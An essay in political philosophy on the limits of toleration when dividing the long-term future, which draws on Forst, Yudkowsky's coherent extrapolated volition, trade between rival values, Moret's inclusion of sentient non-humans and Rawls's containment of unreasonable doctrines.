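# Limits of Toleration: Which Values Deserve a Share of the Long-Term Future

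## What it means to give a value a share of the future

Toleration means choosing not to suppress something one objects to, up to a limit. The idea became central to European political thought after the Reformation, when Catholics and Protestants had to find a way to live side by side, and later writers extended it to political dissent, sexuality and cultural minorities. Toleration also raises a newer question about the long-term future. If people with rival values agree to divide the resources of that future, or to govern it together, they have to decide whether to include people whose values most of them find abhorrent.

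The future could be very large. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite an estimate of 100 trillion future people if humanity never leaves Earth, or about 10,000 for each person alive today, and far higher estimates if humanity settles other stars. They advise treating such numbers with strong caution. They also report that almost no political philosophy explicitly addresses such long time spans, so anyone asking which values should get a share of the future has to draw on older writing on toleration and a small recent literature on dividing the cosmos.

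Some of that recent literature is optimistic. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a society in which most people hold common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians, who think the best world contains the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get a future close to the best they could hope for, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies. *Stratified Utopia*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, relies on a similar premise, that where values call for different resources, each resource goes to whoever values it most.

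A reader commenting on *Stratified Utopia* identifies its weak point, which is that some people's utopias are "mutually net negative". One person may think wild nature is full of suffering, while another thinks life in a fully managed environment is torture for everyone in it. Neither means any harm, but each objects to what would happen in the other's share, however far away it is. The problem is much worse when one party wants somebody to suffer.

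### Who takes part, with what weight, and for what use

In this report, a share of the future means any lasting claim that an agreement gives to the holders of a value: resources they control, votes in joint decisions, or a veto. Deciding whether a group should get a share involves three decisions that people often treat as one: who takes part in the agreement, how much weight each party gets, and what each party may do with its share.

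If one of ten equal-sized groups enjoys torturing others, the other nine could admit it to the negotiations, give it a tenth of the galaxies and a tenth of the votes, and forbid torture everywhere. They could instead give it the galaxies but no vote on common rules. Or they could exclude it from the negotiations and still leave its members enough to live well.

An argument about one of these decisions rarely settles the others. Someone can fully accept the case for wide participation and still want a ban on torture. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if only a few people hold power, those few are less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view, which is a reason for wide participation. They also point out that what bargainers obtain depends on the power each brings and on what would happen if talks failed, which concerns weight. And they warn that a majority could ban activities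 that it values little but a minority prizes, which concerns use.

The decisions affect one another, however. A veto can give a small group more influence than its resources suggest. A ban on some use can make a share worthless to a holder who wanted it only for that use.

### The rights of persons and the claims of their values

A man who dreams of torturing others has a right not to be tortured and a right to a fair trial, and on most accounts he may speak and vote like anyone else. These rights don't oblige anyone to give him a galaxy in which to realise his dream. Rainer Forst, a German political philosopher, describes a similar attitude in *Toleration*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under what he calls the respect conception, citizens recognise one another as moral and political equals even though they differ fundamentally about how to live. They can respect a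 person while thinking that person's beliefs quite wrong.

There is also a psychological reason to distinguish people from the values they hold. David Althaus's *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* notes that some people with malevolent traits such as sadism do not endorse their urges and would change them if they could, while others endorse them and regard empathy as weakness. Setting resources aside for sadism would not benefit the people who want to be rid of it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, which Althaus co-wrote, describes the followers of political and religious fanaticism as often ordinary people in search of meaning, many of them capable of reform. An agreement that permanently reserves a share for the values someone holds today may therefore remain in force after that person has abandoned them.

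### Four groups

Four imaginary groups cover the main kinds of harmful values.

Sadists enjoy the pain of others. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann 2018) surveys ways in which suffering could occur on an astronomical scale. Baumann hopes that sadists will be rare and that social pressure or law might restrain them, but he adds that new technology could multiply the harm they do.

The dominators want to rule others, which they can do without making them suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine digital minds designed to be incapable of complaint and even happy in their servitude, and think this might still be bad. A rule against inflicting pain would not stop a dominator whose subjects are content.

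The retributivists want the wicked to suffer forever. Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve punishment in some proportion to the wrong, but this group recognises no upper limit. Althaus and his co-authors asked survey respondents whether we should create hell if it did not exist. Unlike sadists, retributivists regard the suffering as just and may take no pleasure in it. The distinction can blur, though. Althaus quotes Thomas Aquinas's remark that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". The definition of the wicked can also shift, and for a fanatic it may include everyone who rejects the ideology.

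Indifferent people want something other than suffering, such as cheap food, scientific knowledge or entertainment, and do not care whether others suffer in the process. Baumann's example is factory farming, where keeping animals in miserable conditions is the cheapest way to meet demand. His category of suffering as a by-product also includes people who would prefer a harmless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires. Many people who would recoil from sadists fit that description. If the parties to an agreement excluded all of them, they might have to exclude themselves.

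For the sadists, the dominators and the retributivists, harm or subjection is the aim, whereas for the indifferent it is a side effect. Baumann organises much of his typology around this difference, calling risks "agential" when agents intend the harm and "incidental" when the harm is a by-product. The two groups would respond differently if offered what they want without a victim. People who want cheap meat can take a substitute that tastes the same and costs no more, but a sadist who insists on real pain will turn down any substitute. Althaus expects that altruists could compensate a merely selfish group for adopting a slightly less efficient method that causes far less suffering, but would find it much harder to strike a bargain with a group that places positive value on suffering.

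Althaus and his co-authors argue that intended harm will plausibly become the dominant source of future harm. They say that intentions predict later conduct, which is partly why the law treats murder as worse than manslaughter. They also say that technology tends to remove harms nobody wants. Deaths from infectious disease and starvation, for example, have fallen dramatically since 1800. Factory farming is a counterexample, because greater technical power made a side effect much larger. According to Forethought's essay, it did not exist in 1900 and accounted for over 70 billion slaughtered land animals by 2025. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that harmless substitutes will become cheap and that people will bother to adopt them. Without that assumption, knowing whether a group causes harm as an aim or as a side effect helps us predict how it will respond to alternatives and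 offers, but is much less useful for predicting how much suffering it will cause.

### Where the limit of toleration lies

Forst, who refers readers to Preston King's 1976 treatment of the subject, breaks toleration into three components. The first is an objection. The tolerant person must think the belief or practice wrong, since otherwise the attitude would be indifference or approval. The second is reasons to accept it nonetheless. In *Toleration and Democracy*, Forst (2017) stresses that these reasons override the objection without removing it, so the tolerant person still thinks the practice wrong. The third is reasons to reject, and toleration ends where these are stronger than the reasons to accept. In *Between Domination and Justice*, Forst adds that reasons to reject must be weightier than those behind a mere objection.

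A group might plan to fill its galaxies with simple, contented creatures. A neighbour who prizes art and learning may think this a terrible waste but still let the plan go ahead, because the group's members are equals with their own idea of a good life and because a fight would badly harm everyone. If the creatures turn out to be in agony, the neighbour has a more serious kind of reason to intervene, and must judge whether it outweighs the case for leaving the group alone. Almost everyone objects to the sadists, and there are familiar reasons for tolerating people one objects to, so the dispute is over the third component, the reasons that would outweigh the case for toleration.

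Abhorrence alone does not justify excluding a value. Forst argues that a racist who restrains his wish to discriminate is not tolerant. Calling him tolerant would treat his prejudice as a respectable objection, when he ought to give it up. Parties who want to exclude a value therefore have to identify what is wrong with it.

Giving a value a share of the future also requires more than toleration normally does. Tolerating a practice means not interfering with it, and others can let a group keep land it already holds without doing anything. But they have to act to give the group an unclaimed galaxy or a vote on everybody's laws. The reasons for leaving a group alone may not be enough to justify giving it resources or power.

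The parties cannot tolerate everything, even in principle. If the dominators want to rule their neighbours and the neighbours want to be free, no policy can let both do as they want. Karl Popper also warned, in his paradox of tolerance, that a society that tolerates even the enemies of toleration may lose its toleration over time.

Yet any limit that one party draws is likely to look arbitrary to another. The retributivists believe that eternal punishment is justice, and they will see a ban on it as a victory for the soft-hearted. The slogan that the intolerant deserve no toleration helps only a little. Forst calls it potentially dangerous, because those who label a group intolerant are too often one-sided and intolerant themselves. He associates the American critic Stanley Fish with a more radical conclusion, that if every boundary is itself an arbitrary act of intolerance, toleration ends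 as soon as anyone draws one.

Forst replies that this argument conflates people who deny toleration as a norm with people who merely refuse to tolerate that denial. Only the first group has rejected the terms on offer. His reply works only if someone can justify the limit impartially, and a political realist had charged Forst with assuming a level of justification above the parties' conflict. In *Toleration, power and reason*, Forst admits this and says he sees no alternative.

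Even if we grant him that assumption, the distinction does not sort the four groups. It identifies dominators who would subjugate their neighbours, but it seems to miss a sadist who respects every border, demands nothing from the other parties and creates his victims inside his own galaxy. He can sincerely accept mutual toleration among the parties, because the beings he hurts are not parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly observe that farm animals and future digital minds cannot be relied on to protest on their own behalf. We could extend reciprocity to the victims, and perhaps we should, but that goes beyond an agreement the parties make for their own protection.

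Forst himself describes toleration as a "normatively dependent concept", meaning that its limits have to come from some other value. Five positions supply those limits in different ways:

1. Include everyone: each party receives a share whatever it values, and nobody has to pass a moral test to get one.
2. Include reasonable doctrines and contain the rest: as in John Rawls's political philosophy, those who accept fair terms with free and equal others share in governing, while the rest keep their basic rights but may not overturn just institutions.
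3. Restrain only those who would destroy the arrangement: a party loses its place if it threatens the agreement itself, however repugnant or harmless its other wishes may be.
4. Refuse any share to cruelty: the wish that others should suffer earns no resources and no votes, even when its holders keep the peace.
5. Share with the holders while restricting what they may do: every party holds a share, and the same prohibitions, such as one on inflicting extreme suffering, bind them all.

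## The case for including everyone

People who would give sadists a share of the future need not approve of sadism. Their reasons mostly concern the other parties. One reason is fairness, because no group has the right to decide by itself whose values count. Another is peace, because a rule that counts everyone gives no one a motive to fight over who writes it. The third is trade, because people with rival values can often all get most of what they want by trading. These reasons support different kinds of share. Fairness supports giving each party a vote, trade supports giving it resources, and peace supports giving it whatever will keep it from fighting.

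### Counting every living person

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, makes the argument from fairness in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). His proposal, CEV for short, is that the builders of an extremely powerful AI should give it the goal of doing what humanity would agree on wanting if people could think under much better conditions.

Yudkowsky starts with one person, Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Since Fred wants the diamond, Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is for box B. The AI would model the mind of every living human and work out what each would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also model how people influence one another as they grow up together.

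People's wish to be better removes some harmful desires from their volition. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become less hateful. A less hateful Fred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

The AI then compares everyone's volitions. It acts where they agree and leaves the options open where they diverge or where it cannot predict them. It considers how strong and settled a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky at first also wanted to make it easier for people to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. While writing the paper, he decided to leave that rule as something people might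 choose later, because he did not want to build in compromises that nobody could undo. The procedure is only a starting point, which humanity's joint volition could rewrite, replace with a constitution or a legislature, or shut down.

Yudkowsky's proposal gives every living human the same standing, including the people who build the machine, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote. He considers giving more weight to the wise and the kind but dislikes the idea, because somebody would have to define wisdom, and programmers who wrote in their own definition would be "taking over the world by proxy". He also refuses to write in a bill of rights, since he thinks that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. His later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, makes the same point with the example of the ancient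 Greeks, who might have told such a machine to maximise glorious deaths in battle.

When critics asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers built the AI, he replied with a thought experiment. He imagines terrorists who are skilled enough to succeed and cautious enough to fear that their own mistakes might ruin the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building the same machine. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would refuse. The only advice he might accept is advice he would also want them to follow. So they would give the American the same advice that Yudkowsky himself follows, which is not to trust his present self, to work out what he would think if he knew more, and to include the whole world, since they could never persuade him to include only Muslims.

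Most readers would condemn those programmers if they built an AI on their own values alone. Neither the programmers nor anyone else could defend doing this by saying that their values are the right ones, because every group would say so. This is a good argument against letting one group impose its whole moral code, but a weaker one against imposing any prohibition at all. We could give the terrorists the advice "Do not torture" and also accept it from them, so it may pass the same test. The argument also needs builders who admit they could be wrong, because a programmer with no doubts about his scripture would see no reason to include other people's values.

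Yudkowsky acknowledges that his proposal could turn out very badly. Perhaps only 20% of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The rest might approve a rule letting anyone with computing power do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would pass because it would disadvantage only those who care about fairness, a minority of the six billion people then alive. He calls this "a real possibility" but still declines to exclude it in advance. The builders may refuse to run the machine, or may appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the outcome and answers yes or no, but they may not edit the result.

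The account on Arbital adds a safeguard. The extrapolated volition of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, gets a yes-or-no vote on what humanity has chosen. If the vote is no, the AI starts again with all living humans but discards any part of their extrapolated decision-making that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. Yudkowsky thinks nobody could coherently object to this, because anyone who approves of acting unilaterally has no ground for complaint when others do it to him. That is a neat reply to the person excluded, but a leading proposal for counting everyone still lets its builders trigger an exclusion, even though the 2004 paper had denied them any special standing.

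### A rule nobody needs to fight over

One of Yudkowsky's stated aims in 2004 was to avoid giving living people a motive to fight over the AI's initial design. If the design favours one group, every other group has a reason to seize or sabotage the project. In a later account on Arbital, he compares the situation to two scientists quarrelling over the mass of the electron. Each would hate to have the other's figure written into a machine, and neither wants to split the difference, but they might agree to give the machine sound rules of inference and let it find the answer. Similarly, people who disagree about values might agree on a procedure, at least while nobody knows what it will produce.

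If Alice wants the AI to follow her volition and Bob wants it to follow his, both need the support of Carol, Dennis and Evelyn, who have no reason to prefer either. All five could settle on including everyone equally, because that option stands out and each expects the others to settle on it too. Yudkowsky calls such an option a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

A commenter on the same Arbital page doubts that an equal vote for everyone alive is such an obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, a traditionalist might count every human who has ever lived, and a parent of many children might count future generations. The commenter also argues that equal votes are an odd way to prevent conflict, because they would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people who could do the most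 to wreck the agreement. If peace is the aim, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to defect.

One can grant this and make the peace argument on practical grounds, without appealing to fairness. On this version, people's values are counted to secure their cooperation, which implies no judgement about moral worth. The parties include anyone who could otherwise block the agreement, break it or race to control the technology first. Parties who care about outsiders can use part of their own share to help them.

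This version has the advantage of not requiring that sadists deserve anything, but it covers only people who can disrupt the agreement. It gives a large share to a sadistic general with an army and nothing to a dozen sadists without money or allies. Harmless people without power also get nothing. On Arbital, Yudkowsky still includes young children and tribes who have never heard of AI, partly because their relatives might take offence and partly because a simple boundary is easier to agree on. But he also thinks that only a jerk would ignore them, which is an appeal to fairness.

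Powerful parties may not choose peace either. The economist Robin Hanson claimed that every side can expect more from compromise than from all-out conflict. In a reply on the economics site Econlib (2009), a colleague asked whether some parties might have a comparative advantage in conflict, and pointed out that one willing combatant is enough to start a fight. A group that expects to win may turn down an equal vote and demand much more. The other parties must then decide whether to accept those demands to keep the peace.

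### What each side can get by trading

Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may each do better, on average, by compromising than by fighting for everything. He writes with people who want to reduce suffering in mind, so his case for compromise does not come from indifference to cruelty. He wants to encourage compromise through moral tolerance, democracy, trade, social stability and global governance. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* states that compromise can get each side in a dispute more of what it wants than its fractional share of power would suggest.

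MacAskill and Moorhouse's essay for Forethought describes an example of this, in which a common-sense majority and a utilitarian minority divide the galaxies. The essay gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the majority has 99% of the power and the utilitarians have 1%. Suppose also that a fight wastes nothing and that each side's chance of winning everything equals its share of power. By fighting, the majority can expect 99% of the value of its ideal future, and the utilitarians 1% of theirs.

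Now suppose the majority places 99.5% of its value on the Milky Way and 0.5% on all other galaxies combined, while the utilitarians value each of the billion reachable galaxies equally. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the utilitarians take the rest, both groups do better than they would by fighting, since the majority gets 99.5% of what it wants and the utilitarians get all but a billionth of what they want.

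However, the majority gains little. If it placed 2% of its value on distant galaxies, the same division would leave it with 98%, and it would refuse the deal unless it also got some of those galaxies. More generally, both sides can do better than they would in a war that destroys nothing only if the fractions of value they receive add up to more than one. In the Milky Way case, they add up to almost two. If war would be destructive, more deals would be worthwhile, because each side could expect less from fighting.

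MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several differences that make such trades possible. One group may want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve beautiful regions of space. Groups may also differ in where and how soon they want resources, and in how much risk they accept. Sometimes two groups can share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create a society of beings who are both blissful and wise. Advanced AI might help by enforcing contracts and finding deals that humans would miss.

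Trade becomes much harder, though, when both sides value resources linearly, meaning that they want the thousandth galaxy as much as the first. Unless they can share the same galaxies or prefer different ones, they can only split them, and one side's gain is the other's loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect linear preferences to become more common as people grow rich and satisfy their other wants. A bargain struck today might therefore satisfy many people with few resources, while the same people, once rich, might want as many galaxies as they could get.

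Similar values can also be harder to reconcile than different ones. In the essay's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but serve different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Either of them could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment. According to the essay, threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

In his summary of Forethought's essay *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he thinks that trade and some people reaching the right moral view are enough to raise the expected value of the future comfortably above 1% of the best achievable. His best guess is 5–10% if humanity survives. His "big caveat" is that this optimism leaves aside the risk of astronomical suffering, the kind of outcome a sadist would try to bring about through trade.

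### The four groups

The Milky Way deal works because neither side minds much what the other does with its galaxies. Suppose instead that sadists hold a tenth of the power and everyone else cares about their victims. The majority considers a galaxy of torture as bad as a flourishing galaxy is good. If the parties divide the galaxies nine to one, the majority scores 90 for its own galaxies and loses 10 for the sadists', for a total of 80. If they fight over all the galaxies, the majority has a 90% chance of scoring 100 and a 10% chance of scoring −100, which also averages 80. The sadists can expect 10 either way. Neither side gains from trade, except by avoiding the losses from fighting.

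The result is worse if the majority thinks that any large hell is about as bad as a universe full of torture. If the galaxies are divided, the majority then gets 90 from its own territory and −100 from the hell, a total of −10. Fighting still averages 80, so the majority would rather fight. Sadists who also want ordinary things might agree to give up torture in exchange for them, but then the other parties are trading for limits on what the sadists do with their share, and the trade argument no longer supports letting the sadists do as they like.

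Fairness requires giving sadists a vote, not a galaxy of their own. Extrapolation might remove the cruelty of those who, like Fred, wish they were better people. Those who endorse their cruelty would keep it, but under CEV they could not make it policy while most people strongly opposed them.

The dominators resemble Dennis, a character in Yudkowsky's paper who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks us to recommend a general rule without mentioning our own names. Nobody would then recommend putting Dennis in charge, so he gets the same vote as everyone else. Trade may satisfy a dominator who wants to rule beings he creates, if the other parties don't mind and his subjects have no say. But a dominator who wants to rule the other parties has nothing to offer them, because he can get what he wants only by subjugating them. He is also the most likely to be the one party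 willing to fight.

The people whom retributivists want to punish resist them. Yudkowsky remarks that even selfish people would not vote to throw themselves into everlasting hell. This resistance protects sinners who have a vote, but it does less for people born later in the retributivists' own territory. Trade fails here because a retributivist who believes that justice requires punishment objects when the wicked thrive in a distant galaxy, and his neighbours object when he punishes the wicked in his own.

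Trade works best with people who are indifferent. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that even if most people care little about digital minds, a minority that does care could bargain for better treatment wherever it would require little sacrifice from others. But indifferent people are also the danger in Yudkowsky's worst case, because they could vote for a rule that permits torture without enjoying torture themselves. Arbital offers some reassurance about animals, because most people would gain little from hurting them once technology has made everyone rich, so a small minority that felt strongly could prevail. This reasoning fails if the majority would gain a great deal, for example from owning artificial people as slaves.

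### Why the count stops at living humans

The likely victims in these cases have no vote. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed letting the extrapolated majority decide later whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. On Arbital he gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out at the start. First, we might be wrong about their moral importance, and human volitions can always add protections for them if they judge that to be right. Second, extrapolated animals might want something dreadful, such as to rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Third, other mammals neither sponsor the project nor threaten to withdraw support from it.

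Yudkowsky concedes that the worries about error and dreadful preferences would equally justify the builders in counting only themselves, since they might be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and other people's volitions might contain some horror too. So his case for excluding the mammals has to depend mainly on their having no part in the bargain. He excludes the dead on similar grounds, saying that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". He does count infants, though they cannot withdraw support either.

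Adrià Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* rejects this human-only boundary. Moret asks us to imagine an AI that extrapolates the values of only men, or only the chief executive of the company that built it. After long reflection, the chief executive might care about everyone else as much as himself, but few of us would accept the risk that he wouldn't. Moret thinks non-humans face a greater risk if only humans count, because humans already cause animals immense suffering for the sake of taste. Digital minds may be at even greater risk, because a suffering population of them could be copied and maintained with few resources, and others might not recognise that they suffer.

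Moret therefore proposes to count every being, present or future, that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient. At each moment the AI would act on the volitions of the beings that exist then, adding new ones as they appear. He rejects the simpler rule of serving everyone who would exist after an action, because the AI could then create vast numbers of minds that are easy to please, satisfy them, and neglect everybody else.

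If only humans count, the sadist's victims depend on the humans who happen to care about them. Under Moret's rule, the victims count as soon as they exist. Moret thinks the wish to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have, so the sadist would keep his vote but his victims would outvote him. Moret gives a similar reply to the worry about animals with violent preferences, since their prey would count too. He concludes that his rule would make it almost impossible for the AI to cause or allow astronomical suffering.

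That conclusion assumes that the AI can recognise suffering in very unfamiliar minds. It also leaves a gap, because victims get no vote until somebody has created them. And if every new being gets a vote, anyone who can create beings can add votes. Moret answers that the existing volitions would understand this and would avoid letting simple-minded newcomers swamp them. This answer works better against accidental swamping than against a deliberate attempt, since a coalition with enough influence could create allies knowing exactly how they would vote.

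Moret is unsure whether anyone should try to implement his proposal. An AI built to value digital minds might create them in enormous numbers and then misjudge their suffering, and an error that reversed its goal would be worse. He also fears that if some of the people in charge strongly prefer to count only humans, a campaign to include animals could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. Counting animals may be fair, but people whose cooperation the agreement needs may refuse to join if animals are included.

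## Rawls: sharing with reasonable doctrines and containing the rest

Yudkowsky would give every living human a say regardless of their values, whereas the American philosopher John Rawls attached a moral condition. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how a just society can last when its citizens hold irreconcilable religious, philosophical and moral views. He answered that citizens who are willing to deal fairly with one another can agree on principles of justice despite these deeper disagreements, and that society must keep everyone else from overturning those principles.

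Rawls was thinking of a constitutional democracy whose citizens live under the same laws. People would be in that position if they had to make common rules for the whole future, but not if they divided the galaxies and then left one another alone.

### Why free people go on disagreeing

Rawls calls a worldview a comprehensive doctrine if it covers what is valuable in human life as a whole, as Catholicism and utilitarianism do. He thinks that intelligent, well-meaning people who can think and speak freely will never all agree on one. He attributes this to what he calls the burdens of judgement, which are ordinary difficulties in careful thinking. Evidence on hard questions is complex and often conflicts. People who agree about which considerations matter may still weigh them differently. Moral concepts such as dignity have vague boundaries, so people must use judgement in hard cases. People's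 experiences affect how they assess evidence, and those experiences differ greatly in a large modern society. Often there are strong considerations on both sides. No society has room for every value, so its members must give up some things they cherish.

Two people might agree on every fact about a distant galaxy and still disagree, without either being stupid or selfish, about whether to leave it wild or fill it with happy beings. Rawls therefore regards lasting disagreement as the normal result of freedom, and thinks only oppression could hold a whole society to one doctrine. His example is medieval Europe, where Catholic unity depended on the Inquisition, but he believes a society united behind the liberal philosophy of Kant or Mill would need state coercion too.

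He distinguishes this "reasonable pluralism" from "pluralism as such", the whole variety of views people hold for any reason, including prejudice, ignorance and narrow self-interest. Rawls thinks principles of justice have to accommodate disagreement that comes from the free use of reason, because nobody is at fault for it, but he sees no similar need to adjust them to suit racists or fanatics.

### Reasonable people and what they can agree on

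For Rawls, a reasonable person is willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep to them, provided others do the same. He also accepts the burdens of judgement and concludes from them that he should not use state power to impose his doctrine on people who can reasonably reject it, even if he is certain that his religion is true.

Someone can be rational without being reasonable. An extortionist may choose the best means to his ends but have no interest in fair terms. Rawls says that rational agents come close to being psychopathic when they care only about benefits to themselves.

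Reasonable people can support the same principles for different reasons. A Christian may defend freedom of conscience because she thinks God wants only freely given faith, a follower of Kant because he values autonomy, and a utilitarian because persecution makes people miserable. Rawls calls this an overlapping consensus. He contrasts it with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because it cannot win. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century had such a truce, and either side would have suppressed the other if it had become strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, a group that gains power still keeps the terms because its members believe in them.

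This exposes a weakness in the peace argument for including everyone. If the parties give a sadistic general a share because he has an army, they have a reason to take it back when the army shrinks, and he has a reason to demand more when it grows. Such shifts in power would be hard to avoid over thousands of years. But Rawls has no way to make the general believe in fair terms, so Rawlsian stability is possible only among people who already accept such terms or come to accept them by living under them.

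Rawls also holds that when citizens decide on the constitution or on basic justice, they should rely on public reason, meaning considerations that other reasonable citizens could accept. A Catholic legislator defending a law on who may vote, for example, may cite the pope only if in due course she also offers public reasons. Jonathan Quong, a political philosopher who has developed Rawls's theory, would extend this requirement to all political decisions.

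"Could accept" is a hypothetical standard, so it doesn't require anyone to actually consent. According to *Public Justification*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists stopped requiring actual consent partly because they wanted to justify uses of power that go against what people actually want. Yudkowsky's extrapolation is also hypothetical, but he starts with each person's own wishes, while Rawls starts with a commitment to fairness that some people lack.

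### Containing unreasonable doctrines

For Rawls, unreasonable people cannot block a principle of justice by rejecting it. A racist's objection to equal rights, however sincere or widespread, is no reason against them. Rawls also thinks that doctrines opposed to democratic freedoms will probably always exist, and that society must contain them "like war and disease" to keep them from destroying just institutions.

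Rawls never explains what containing unreasonable doctrines involves. In *Political Liberalism and the Preventive Containment of Unreasonable Beliefs and Behavior*, Pennanen finds three approaches in the literature. Liberals may decline to argue with people who reject their starting point. They may suppress illiberal ideas only when these pose a clear and imminent danger. Or they may act earlier, before a movement becomes too strong to stop. On political speech, Rawls is close to the second approach. He thought that suppressing even subversive advocacy amounts to a partial suspension of democracy, which only a constitutional emergency can justify. He had already argued for similar restraint towards the intolerant in 1971.

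In *Politicizing Political Liberalism*, Badano and Nuti (2024) define containment as stopping views that conflict with basic liberal democratic values from gaining more influence. They think the response should depend on how serious the threat is, and they assign much of the work to ordinary citizens, political parties and city governments to keep legal repression to a minimum. They would address the legitimate grievances of people who support illiberal movements, but would not excuse that support or concede the movements' illegitimate demands.

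Containment can make a group's views more extreme. Pennanen cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's finding that this tends to happen when people discuss a subject only with others who agree with them. If a society shuts a group out of public debate, its members will go on talking to each other in private. Parties to an agreement about the future could create the same problem on a much larger scale by sending everyone with an abhorrent view to the same remote galaxy.

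### What society still owes unreasonable people

The philosopher Marilyn Friedman objected in 2000 that Rawls excludes unreasonable people from the "legitimation pool", the group whose acceptance makes political power legitimate. Quong answered part of this objection in *The Rights of Unreasonable Citizens* (2004). He says people outside the pool keep the ordinary rights and benefits of citizenship. They have no part in determining those rights, but a fair society can justify giving them the same rights as everyone else. A neo-Nazi is therefore still entitled to a fair trial and police protection.

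However, Quong says nobody has a right to be unreasonable. He accepts the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that people have a right to do some things that are wrong, such as spending a fortune on luxuries and giving nothing to charity. But he thinks rights exist to uphold a fair society of free and equal citizens, so they cannot protect an attempt to destroy one. On this view, Nazis who campaign against equal citizenship are not exercising a right, because their main aim is unreasonable. Parents who choose a strict religious school have at least some reasonable aims, so the state must weigh their claim against the effect on their children's sense of justice.

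Quong would leave some unreasonable people alone, such as a reclusive religious community that makes little effort to spread its views, because they pose hardly any threat to liberal institutions. A politically active group poses a greater threat, and on his view the state may restrict its basic rights for extremely compelling public reasons. Pennanen replies that everything then depends on judging how serious the threat is, as it did for Rawls, and that the claim about rights adds little.

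That criticism is fair about speech, but Quong's claim is stronger when people ask for resources. It explains why a sadist's ordinary rights do not entitle him to a galaxy in which to torture.

Pennanen reports a more basic objection from the political theorist Matt Sleat. People deciding how to divide a cake fairly can ignore someone who wants all of it, but it does not follow that forcing him to accept the division is consistent with his freedom. Liberals have traditionally said that power is legitimate when the people subject to it have reason to accept it, and Sleat thinks they should admit that they are simply coercing those who have no such reason. A political liberal can admit this and still say that the alternative is to let the greedy person take the cake from everyone else.

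Kelly and McPherson would instead leave fewer people outside the pool. In *On tolerating the unreasonable* (2001), they distinguish between philosophically unreasonable and politically unreasonable people. A believer may deny the burdens of judgement, holding that anyone who doubts his scripture must be stupid or wicked, while fully accepting that doubters have the same rights as he has. Kelly and McPherson say that society must tolerate such people and treat them as parties to the social contract. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum similarly objects that many citizens who respect one another, including followers of major religions, hold doctrines that would not meet Rawls's intellectual standards.

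Their amendment suits an agreement about the future well. The other parties need a fanatic to leave their galaxies alone and respect everyone's rights, but they don't need him to agree with them about the limits of human reason. His confidence may still be a warning sign, since someone who thinks doubters are wicked may later decide that they don't deserve equal rights.

Permanent exclusion would also leave no room for people to change. *The reasons of the unreasonable* treats the various groups of unreasonable citizens as open to change and argues that more of them should be included because respect for people extends to the commitments and affiliations that matter to them. Besch (2024) suggests that equal respect can be compatible with giving some people less influence over public justification, within permissible limits. Parties who wanted a middle course could apply this suggestion by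 hearing an unreasonable group's objections without letting the group block a decision.

### Whether the test is circular

Besides objecting to the loss of rights, Friedman argues that Rawls defines reasonable people partly by their acceptance of liberal values, then offers their acceptance of liberal principles as evidence that those principles are legitimate. If he had chosen different people, he would have got a different result. The reply that the excluded keep their rights does not answer this objection.

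Quong also replies that political liberalism is meant to work out what people who already see one another as free and equal can justify to one another, not to convert people who reject it. In *Reasons For a Liberalism Without Perfection*, he told the interviewer, Marshall, that pluralism is a fact about liberal societies in particular, not a constraint imposed on liberalism from outside. An argument among people who share a starting point is not circular merely because it uses that starting point.

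The problem, as the political theorist Billingham points out, is that perfectionists, who think the state may promote good ways of living, can also define their own group of reasonable citizens and claim with equal right to justify their policies to all of them. Less friendly groups could do the same.

David Estlund developed this problem into a formal argument in *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998). He begins with the rule that a doctrine may serve as a premise in justifying political power only if all reasonable citizens can accept it, and that nobody else's acceptance matters. The rule is itself such a premise, so all reasonable citizens must be able to accept it too.

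If the rule said "redheads" instead of "reasonable citizens", it would fail its own test, because many redheads would think it absurd to give redheads a veto over political principles. To pass, a version of the rule has to name what Estlund calls an insular group, one whose members all recognise one another's vetoes and nobody else's.

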